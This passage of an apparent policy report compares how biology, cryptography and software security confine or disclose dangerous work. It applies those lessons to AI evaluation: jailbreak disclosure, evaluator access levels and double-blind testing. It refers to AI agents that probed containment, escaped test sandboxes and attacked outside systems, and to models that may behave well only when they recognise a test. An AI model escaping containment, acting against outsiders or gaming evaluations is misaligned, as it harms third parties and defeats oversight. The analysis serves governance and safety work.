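Keeping that tool's code secret did little to stop agents from reproducing the function tested. Withholding the rest of the paper would also have helped little, since agents did equally well with just the abstract. For ProteinMPNN, however, the full text improved average scores by 7.7 percentage points. Muthupandiyan and colleagues caution that three tools are too few to generalize from, and their results do not show that agents can copy a complete tool.

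Agents of this kind can reduce the worked example's *T* from months to hours for a simple tool. Withholding the tool's code then achieves almost nothing and makes it harder for other researchers to check the work. For a complex tool such as RFdiffusion3, withholding code may still provide a useful delay, though probably a shorter one with each generation of agents.

The agents also depended on training data that the researchers gave them, which suggests that controlling rare and dangerous data may work better than hiding code. But controlling data can work only where no good substitute exists. The original data for the molecular tool was unavailable, and a substitute set of about a million molecules was sufficient.

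*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) describes how an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to repeat a study that had weakened a biological model's safeguard. The original researchers had withheld their dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources. The work took a weekend and cost about $760.

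The engineer had an advantage over the original team because other researchers had since published useful code. The improvement on new test data was too small to be statistically reliable. Righetti and colleagues judged that their result did not increase the current threat, since stronger models were already public. They still sent a draft to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days.

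### When restrictions hamper defenders

Limits on dangerous knowledge and tools also affect people who need them for defence. Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

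Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Unlike Hugging Face, its attackers had faced no safety filters. Willison, a software developer, argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may therefore be making them less safe.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, but weaker evidence that developers should remove them, since Hugging Face completed its analysis with another model. Attackers can also use the open weights that helped Hugging Face, and can strip out any safeguards that remain.

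If researchers share an attack method only with large AI companies, smaller organisations have to defend themselves without knowing about it. Righetti and colleagues favour giving powerful biological tools only to users whose identities have been verified, and a similar arrangement could give defenders access to restricted models and findings. Defenders would need approval in advance, because an organisation under attack can't wait for a background check.

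## What happened when other sciences confined or withheld dangerous research?

Biologists, cryptographers and software security researchers have faced the same decisions for decades. Biologists have relied mainly on sealed laboratories and, more recently, on controls over funding. Cryptographers tried reviewing papers before publication, while software security researchers settled on waiting a fixed period before publishing.

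### Biosafety levels and laboratory escapes

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than good laboratory practice. Level 2 is for agents whose diseases are rarely serious, and adds protective clothing, restricted access and cabinets that control the air around a sample. Double doors separate a level 3 laboratory from other work areas. Its air pressure is lower than outside, so air flows inwards, and filters clean the air that leaves. Level 4 is for the deadliest agents, which usually have no treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

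Pathogens also fall into four risk groups, according to how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, stress that choosing a biosafety level requires assessing the procedure as well as the risk group, because the same virus is more dangerous in some experiments than in others. At institutions funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), an internal biosafety committee reviews that assessment. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes strengthening these committees and extending the agency's rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards.

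Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues found public reports of 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes (*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, 2023). Procedural errors, such as poor training or mishandled samples, caused 69.3% of the infections. Half of the infections involved the common bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium and only three involved pathogens in the highest risk group, so the total is a poor guide to the safety of the most secure laboratories.

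The escapes include SARS, which infected laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. In Singapore, a West Nile virus sample was contaminated with the SARS virus. In Beijing, the infection spread outside the laboratory and killed an infected researcher's mother. Reviewers disagree even about these well-known cases. Blacksell and colleagues count four SARS infections among laboratory workers, while Garbuglia and colleagues count six escapes and date them all to 2003.

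Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate from such records. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice the earlier total, although their count covered only three more years. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the gaps in such lists partly to the fact that they rely on laboratories to report their own accidents. The number of laboratories is also uncertain, as published counts of level 4 facilities range from 43 to 110.

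A count of incidents also doesn't show how much their harm varies. Garbuglia and colleagues link a 2019 release of *Brucella* bacteria in Lanzhou, China, to expired disinfectant. By November 2020 the city's health authorities had reported 10,528 cases, about 34 times the number of infections in Blacksell's review.

US rules are meant to catch near misses as well as infections. NIH (2026) already requires institutions to immediately report possible exposures at biosafety levels 3 and 4, and its draft policy would require them to report any incident at those levels. The public can request the reports under freedom of information law.

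### The H5N1 experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The two teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

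Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers but had no legal power over the journals. In late 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details that could help someone misuse the work. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board still wanted people with a legitimate need to receive those details.

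No system existed for deciding who qualified. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that it would be hard to set one up quickly because many countries' laws and interests were involved. In March the board considered revised papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers were published that year.

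Redaction could have kept only some of the information secret. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in September 2011, so other virologists already knew that such a virus was possible. Kawaoka had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not in a single strain. The details might still have saved an attacker time, but by the time the board judged them, the experiments were over and much of the information was public.

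In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and resumed work about a year later.

### From controlling papers to controlling funds

After 2012 the US government focused on which experiments to fund. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research set seven conditions, including that the new virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never arise outside a laboratory, creating it adds a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural outbreak.

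In 2014 government laboratories shipped live anthrax that they should have inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. Staff at another high-containment laboratory discovered the contamination only after receiving the sample. Although none of these accidents involved viruses that researchers had made more dangerous, they led the government to pause funding that October for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, those expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible.

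The Department of Health and Human Services ended its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review above the level of the funding agency. Epstein reports that only four proposals went through this review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth.

Those numbers may mean that little research of this kind was under way, but a survey suggests otherwise. In 63 of 361 responses, biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either the respondents had misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the work. Both possibilities reveal a weakness, because a review can examine only the projects that someone identifies as dangerous.

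The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the work could seriously harm society. Borderline proposals go first to a group of experts at the researcher's institution and then to a single independent body for the whole government, which should normally respond within 90 days.

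The new policy partly addresses the missing projects. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declare harmless. A researcher whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH's detailed guidance and the review body were in place. The ban does not cover private research at institutions without federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping such research would take new legislation. Purely computational work, even work that designs new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a country, institution or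 person on a restricted list.

NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) defends the ban in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, arguing that such work can endanger American lives. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes infectious disease and biosafety experts who warn that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The record can't settle this argument because few projects went through formal review, and a benefit such as an earlier vaccine may appear years later or never.

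### Cryptography: voluntary review

Until the 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. Academic researchers then began to publish powerful encryption methods. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warning that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director said Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

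*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also describes stronger measures. The US patent office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison, and gave no reason or end date. After protests, the government lifted that order in June 1978 and a similar one on a cheap voice scrambler in October.

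In 1980 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's chief lawyer, looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had asked for a security clearance. They proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the NSA's advice could appeal to a committee and could still publish whatever the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

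By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the scheme was still running. The agency had asked for only a few changes, and there was no apparent lasting damage to academic research.

Two sensitive papers are too few to test the scheme, although the outcome looks like a success. The scheme was also never tried on the case that worried the NSA most, an author determined to publish a breakthrough that could seriously damage national security.

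Government secrecy had already proved temporary. Between 1970 and 1974, British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. They kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics found the same ideas independently by 1977. Wallerstein also saw that too much secrecy could weaken the country it was meant to protect, because businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage.

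### Software security: deadlines

Righetti and colleagues offered to delay their biology paper by up to 90 days, a period familiar from software security. In the 1990s, researchers who reported software flaws privately often complained that companies ignored them. Some began publishing every detail at once, which forced companies to act but also helped attackers.

Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise, in which the person who finds a software flaw tells the company first and the public later. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, adopted a standard delay of 45 days before publication, whether or not a patch was ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, began in 2014 with a limit of 90 days. A fixed deadline gives the company time to write a patch but stops it from delaying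 publication indefinitely.

Publicity seems to speed repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reported that companies had fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero sent them under its deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

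Neither result isolates the effect of a deadline. Arora and colleagues studied disclosure rather than deadlines, and researchers may disclose different kinds of flaws in different ways. Project Zero had no comparison group without deadlines, and companies may have started fixing flaws faster for other reasons. A patch also protects only the people who install it, as the attack on OpenAI's machines in July 2026 showed.

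### How the cases compare

| Case | Physical containment | Fix | Who can repeat the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research | Possible for samples, impossible for published findings | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment, often slow to develop | Specialist laboratories | The institution and its public funder |
| Cryptography around 1980 | Impossible, because the hazard is an idea | New codes, though some equipment stays in use for decades | A few dozen academics, plus government agencies | The author, after advice from the NSA |
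| Software flaws | Impossible once someone knows the flaw | Usually a patch | Many skilled people, and increasingly AI agents | The finder, who sets the deadline |
| AI safety research | Possible for a test, harder for copied weights | Often available for a hosted model, but not for every downloaded copy | A few companies at first, then users of open-weight models | Mostly the developer |

Secrecy worked best where it was brief and someone used the time to write a software patch. A disclosure deadline would help much less with a pathogen that has no vaccine in prospect. Confinement suits pathogens because the hazard starts as a physical sample, though human error causes most infections even in confined labs. For research whose main danger is the finding itself, the H5N1 case suggests that review is most useful before the experiment, when the work can still be stopped.

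Reviewing an experiment before it begins requires predicting its result. Some virologists objected to rules about what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce, because they couldn't know a new pathogen's properties in advance. Epstein replies that rules meant to prevent dangerous experiments have to apply before the results are known. AI evaluators have the same problem when they decide how strictly to isolate a test meant to find out how dangerous a model is.

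### Do the comparisons hold for AI?

In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI borrowed from software security when it delayed the release of GPT-2, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison suits AI. Wallerstein had raised similar doubts about applying the cryptography scheme to other fields. That scheme involved a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a government agency that understood their work.

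The comparison with biology is weakest on escape. A pathogen can evolve, but it doesn't search its containment for flaws, as OpenAI's agents did with the package proxy. A laboratory that has handled one virus safely for ten years has good evidence that its precautions work for that virus. Past runs give an evaluator much weaker evidence, because the next model may find a gap that earlier ones missed.

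AI researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can record everything an agent does inside its sandbox and rebuild a damaged environment in minutes. AISI could end its runs in July, whereas nobody can switch off an infection that has spread outside the laboratory. These advantages disappear if a model's weights leak. Stolen weights can be copied at almost no cost and need only enough computing power to run, while a stolen virus sample is of little use without a laboratory and the skill to grow it.

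The "No Blue Sky" principle applies to AI more readily. Before training a model to deceive its testers, researchers could show that ordinary training might produce the same trait. The experiment could then help developers recognise a problem they may face. If ordinary training is unlikely to produce the trait, the researchers may be creating a dangerous model that would otherwise never exist.

Commercial rivalry makes all of these precedents harder to apply to AI. The influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 belonged to a small field that depended heavily on public money, which later gave governments a simple way to enforce limits. The leading AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a rule attached to grants would not cover most of it. They also profit from keeping findings from one another, so when one withholds a result and cites safety, outsiders can't easily tell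 whether it is trying to protect the public or keep a commercial advantage.

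## What is published, what is held back, and who can check it?

Most organisations that test advanced AI publish only part of a result, and how well outsiders can check that result depends on which part they receive.

### From open tests to private reports

The most open evaluations use models and tasks that other researchers can obtain. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of software flaws, describes one from spring 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on a named set of 285 challenges. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading closed models. Anyone who can get the same challenges can download DeepSeek's model and repeat that part of the test. The comparison with closed models is harder to repeat, because their developers decide who may use them and for how long.

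AISI has published only part of SandboxEscapeBench, its test of whether models can break out of containers. The researchers put the code online but limited the public release to known kinds of flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. AISI keeps some tasks private for its own evaluations, partly for security and partly to protect the test's integrity. Outsiders can run the public tasks and look for faults in the method, but they have to trust AISI's scores on the private ones.

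This release gave attackers little new information, since every successful escape used a flaw or misconfiguration that was already public. Keeping some tasks private can also help AISI detect memorisation. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, it may have seen the public ones in training.

Developers publish a system card with most major models. It usually gives test scores and describes the tests without printing the dangerous questions. Readers can compare scores but often can't tell what produced them. For example, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported low rates of deception, but the outside evaluator Apollo Research was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that full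 transcripts could help an evaluator tell whether a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. It also cites a concern that some developers report only results with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it would be after a jailbreak.

Sometimes reviewers see the full evidence and the public gets an edited report. For example, OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face. Readers have to trust METR to judge whether the removals matter, but METR has less reason than OpenAI to make the incident look minor.

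Other findings go mainly to the developer. When CAISI and AISI attacked Anthropic's safeguards, the company gave them its classifiers' scores for each attempt to help them refine their attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* adds that the teams were in daily contact during critical phases. The developer gets everything it needs to make repairs, but the general description given to the public isn't enough to judge how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

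### Nuclear tests in a classified environment

The most secret work concerns nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company's staff may be unable to recognise a dangerous answer. Government experts can recognise one, but they can't put classified questions to a model on an ordinary commercial server.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests ran in a top secret environment, with help from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in such an environment before. The pilot was to continue until February 2025 and include the newer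 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost noted at the time that Anthropic had disclosed no findings.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a safeguard that had come out of the tests. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that Anthropic and NNSA began developing protections together after a year of testing. NNSA had drawn up a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), one of the main difficulties was telling legitimate researchers from people trying to learn how to build a bomb.

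Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real customers' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that NNSA then checked the classifier's judgements. Anthropic reported an accuracy of 96% and began using the classifier on a limited portion of Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that early results from real conversations were good and that Anthropic will share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

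The public knows which models NNSA tested, in what kind of environment, and how the partners built and checked the classifier. Anthropic held back what the testers got its models to reveal, so readers cannot tell how serious a danger the classifier addresses.

The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret alone. Suppose 10 in every million conversations about nuclear technology are dangerous, and the classifier judges both dangerous and harmless ones correctly 96% of the time. In every million conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones but also flag about 40,000 harmless ones. The real error rates may be much lower, but readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure.

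NNSA's involvement is a useful check because its experts know facts that Anthropic's staff don't. But NNSA also helped build the classifier, and no third party can repeat the classified tests. The case for withholding nuclear findings is strong, since no patch can protect against a weapon design once it is known. The case for withholding the classifier's false-alarm rate is much weaker, because Anthropic could publish it without helping anyone build a bomb.

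### Reporting flaws in AI safeguards

Most people who find a bypass, meaning any way around a model's safeguards, work for neither the developer nor a government. Software security deals with such outsiders through coordinated disclosure. On 2 September 2025 AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how far that approach suits AI.

The two agencies consider bounty programmes, which reward people for finding bypasses, and disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report them. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. The agencies want developers to have mature security management before inviting reports, because otherwise nobody may handle the reports properly.

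Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main steps of a disclosure programme. The developer first looks for weaknesses itself and deals with the ones it finds. It then defines what counts as a successful bypass. Each report gets a unique identifier, and the developer provides tools for copying and sharing the conversation so its staff can reproduce the result. This can be difficult because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The agencies warn that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

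The comparison with software is weakest on repairs. A programmer can often find the faulty lines and rewrite them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a flaw may have no precise location yet still be easy to exploit. The developer can retrain the model or adjust the filters around it, but an attacker may still succeed with a slightly different request. At the end of a 90-day deadline, a software company usually has a patch, while an AI developer may have blocked only one version of the attack.

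Developers and researchers disagree about how often jailbreaks can be fixed quickly. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A developer may therefore be able to block each class quickly and still have many left. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found some kind of bypass in every system it had tested.

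AISI and the NCSC left open two questions that make a deadline harder to set. The first is how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used. The same jailbreak may matter little in a shop's chatbot and a great deal in an agent with access to laboratory software. The second is how organisations should handle an attack that works on several companies' models. Publishing the attack after one company has fixed its model would expose the others.

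Of 264 companies that sell AI products, 36% provided no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a leading developer, SpaceXAI (then called xAI), about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

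Companies that accept reports of flaws may restrict what researchers can disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who finds a jailbreak affecting several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

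Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, but it shows that a developer can receive sensitive reports without barring the people who send them from publishing.

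Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would grade each report against a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software fixes for decades.

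A clearinghouse can't provide a fix when none exists. For that case, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise: keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a set period. Users would then know about the weakness without receiving a working attack. Both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but the restrictive wording they quote comes from the companies' own rules.

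### What secrecy costs

Anthropic found its own incidents, one of them about seven months old, only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. This is the strongest evidence against keeping failures private, because if OpenAI had stayed silent, Anthropic might have kept running tests in environments it wrongly believed were sealed.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a company can disclose an incident without disclosing the method. This is a good reply in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic needed to know that models under test had reached outside systems but did not need working attack code to start looking for similar cases. OpenAI later published its own account of two unsanctioned actions that GPT-5.6 Sol took during AISI's test, so a developer can report failures even when they happened at another organisation. Other evaluators need to know the general cause, such as an unsafe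 package proxy, but the full technical details can go privately to whoever maintains the software.

Disclosure of this kind has limits. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face attack, so the warning either came too late or contained too little for AISI to act on. OpenAI made the announcement only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Companies may be slower to report an incident that no outsider has noticed, and no comprehensive system requires them to. When an organisation keeps a failure private, others may repeat it. Impossible tasks, for example, contributed to the incidents at both OpenAI and AISI.

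Describing an incident publicly while withholding the method may warn people, but it does not help other scientists replicate the result. To check a claim that a new attack works, or that a model can't help with a virus, they have to repeat the experiment, which requires the prompts, the settings and access to the same version of the model.

Without replication, the developer often judges its own work. It grades reported jailbreaks against standards that outsiders may never see, and it has a commercial interest in grading them low. Outside evaluators face a milder form of the problem. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR evaluated an OpenAI model, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR did not receive those results.

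Academic researchers lose the most, because few have agreements with the companies. Charnock and colleagues found that methods for examining a model's inner workings had proved most useful on open models, and that no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one. Academics can keep studying the models they can download, but those models have recently been several months behind closed ones in hacking skills. Outside criticism therefore tends to come after a model has been in use for some time.

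### How much access outside evaluators get

Developers can let outsiders check a result without publishing it. How much such a check is worth depends on what the evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests to the model and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each word the model might produce. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues combine these degrees of access with the information and time an evaluator receives, and propose three levels:

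| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | A description of the safeguards, general facts about the training data, and statements about the company's own tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with the option to train the model further | Also the methods behind the company's tests and the settings for tools | Models with large gains in ability |
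| AL3 | White-box | Also full test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Deeper access helps evaluators detect rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is short and the evaluator knows its wording, grey-box access lets them read its probability directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss.

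The time evaluators get matters as much as the depth of their access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time an evaluator can run existing tests, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that fail. Giving evaluators more information doesn't solve this, because they need time to read it.

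Charnock and colleagues think that developers could provide AL2 access now without serious security risks. They may be right about commercial secrets, which evaluators can protect with contracts and controlled connections. The danger to the public is greater, because even AL1 includes models without safeguards, which a dishonest evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. At AL2, the evaluator may also hold a dataset or an attack that makes the model more dangerous, and either could leak.

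At every level, the evaluator has to trust that the company has supplied the model it will release, and a model can change considerably during 20 working days of testing. An evaluator with AL1 access also relies on the company's description of its safeguards and internal results, while one with AL3 access can read the underlying reports. The levels are based on public information about current practice, so some private arrangements may be better or worse than the levels suggest.

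### Weighing access against risk

Developers also need to know what each kind of access could cost them. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on this question and consulted 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present the result as a matrix. Its rows list kinds of access and its columns list what could go wrong. Hurel and colleagues rate a combination high if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes it notably easier, and low if the contribution is small or indirect. These are some of their ratings:

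| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read replies | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Read test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |

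Permission to change a model carries the highest overall risk, because an attacker could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Ordinary requests also carry some risk, since someone who sends enough of them can train a rival model on the replies. Test results can leak and may show an attacker which safeguards are weak.

Hurel and colleagues pair these risks with controls. If an evaluator needs to read the weights, the developer can provide a protected environment that stops anyone from exporting them. Passwords can expire when the test ends, and the two sides can log and review each session. The contract can require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards and to report a newly found dangerous ability within a set number of hours.

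Past leaks are the reason for this caution. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without adequate restrictions, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Keeping the weights on Meta's own servers would have prevented that leak while still allowing many kinds of research.

The matrix helps people plan access but does not verify anything about a model or an evaluator. Its ratings combine published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Google supported the project, although the report does not necessarily represent its views. The report appeared in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A larger gap is that it considers only people who exploit access or make mistakes with it, and sets aside the danger that the model itself will act against outsiders during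 the evaluation.

### Tests that neither side can see

An outside evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, and a developer wants to protect its model weights. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer could keep them and train later models to answer them. If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator could copy them or lose control of them.

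Google DeepMind announced a way round this in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. Google's partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the privacy software organisation OpenMined, the auditing institute AVERI and the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons.

Both the model and the questions go into an enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. In such systems, the hardware produces a signed record of the software running inside, and each side checks that record before releasing the key to its encrypted material. The model then answers the questions inside the enclave, so the evaluator never sees the weights and Google never sees the questions.

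The method can provide strong evidence that the developer did not collect the questions during the test. It can't show that the questions measure anything important, that they had not leaked earlier or that the evaluator drew out the model's full ability. An evaluator would also want proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. The pilot used Google's cloud service to test Google's own model, so the partners had to trust the design of the enclave, though they did not have to rely on Google's word alone.

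Double-blind testing could suit work like NNSA's, where the questions themselves are sensitive. It is less suited to agents that work for hours with many tools, because the tools and the simulated network would probably have to run inside the sealed area too. Charnock and colleagues note that such privacy technology still needs to become more efficient for large computations. Because the developer can't read the questions, it also can't tell whether someone is using an unguarded model for an attack, so evaluators would need another way to monitor such tests.

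### Evaluators inside the company

Another option is to embed evaluators at the company, where they work on its equipment and can study internal records while the weights stay in place. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. Other industries already have suitable precautions, including background checks, escorts, reading rooms for confidential documents and logs of every file a visitor opens.

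Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had an arrangement close to this one when they investigated OpenAI's July incident. They could check OpenAI's account against the original records, which they could not have done by testing the finished model from outside.

The researchers still depended on OpenAI for the records, and they had only six days. A permanent evaluator would have more time and could see failures before they became public, but might come to depend on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers might also carry commercial secrets between them.

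An embedded evaluator's terms of appointment therefore matter as much as their access. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have learned of the 27 June decision to let the hacking evaluation continue, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But they could only have objected internally unless their agreement allowed them to report the decision outside the company.

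## How can tests be watched when there are too many for people to follow?

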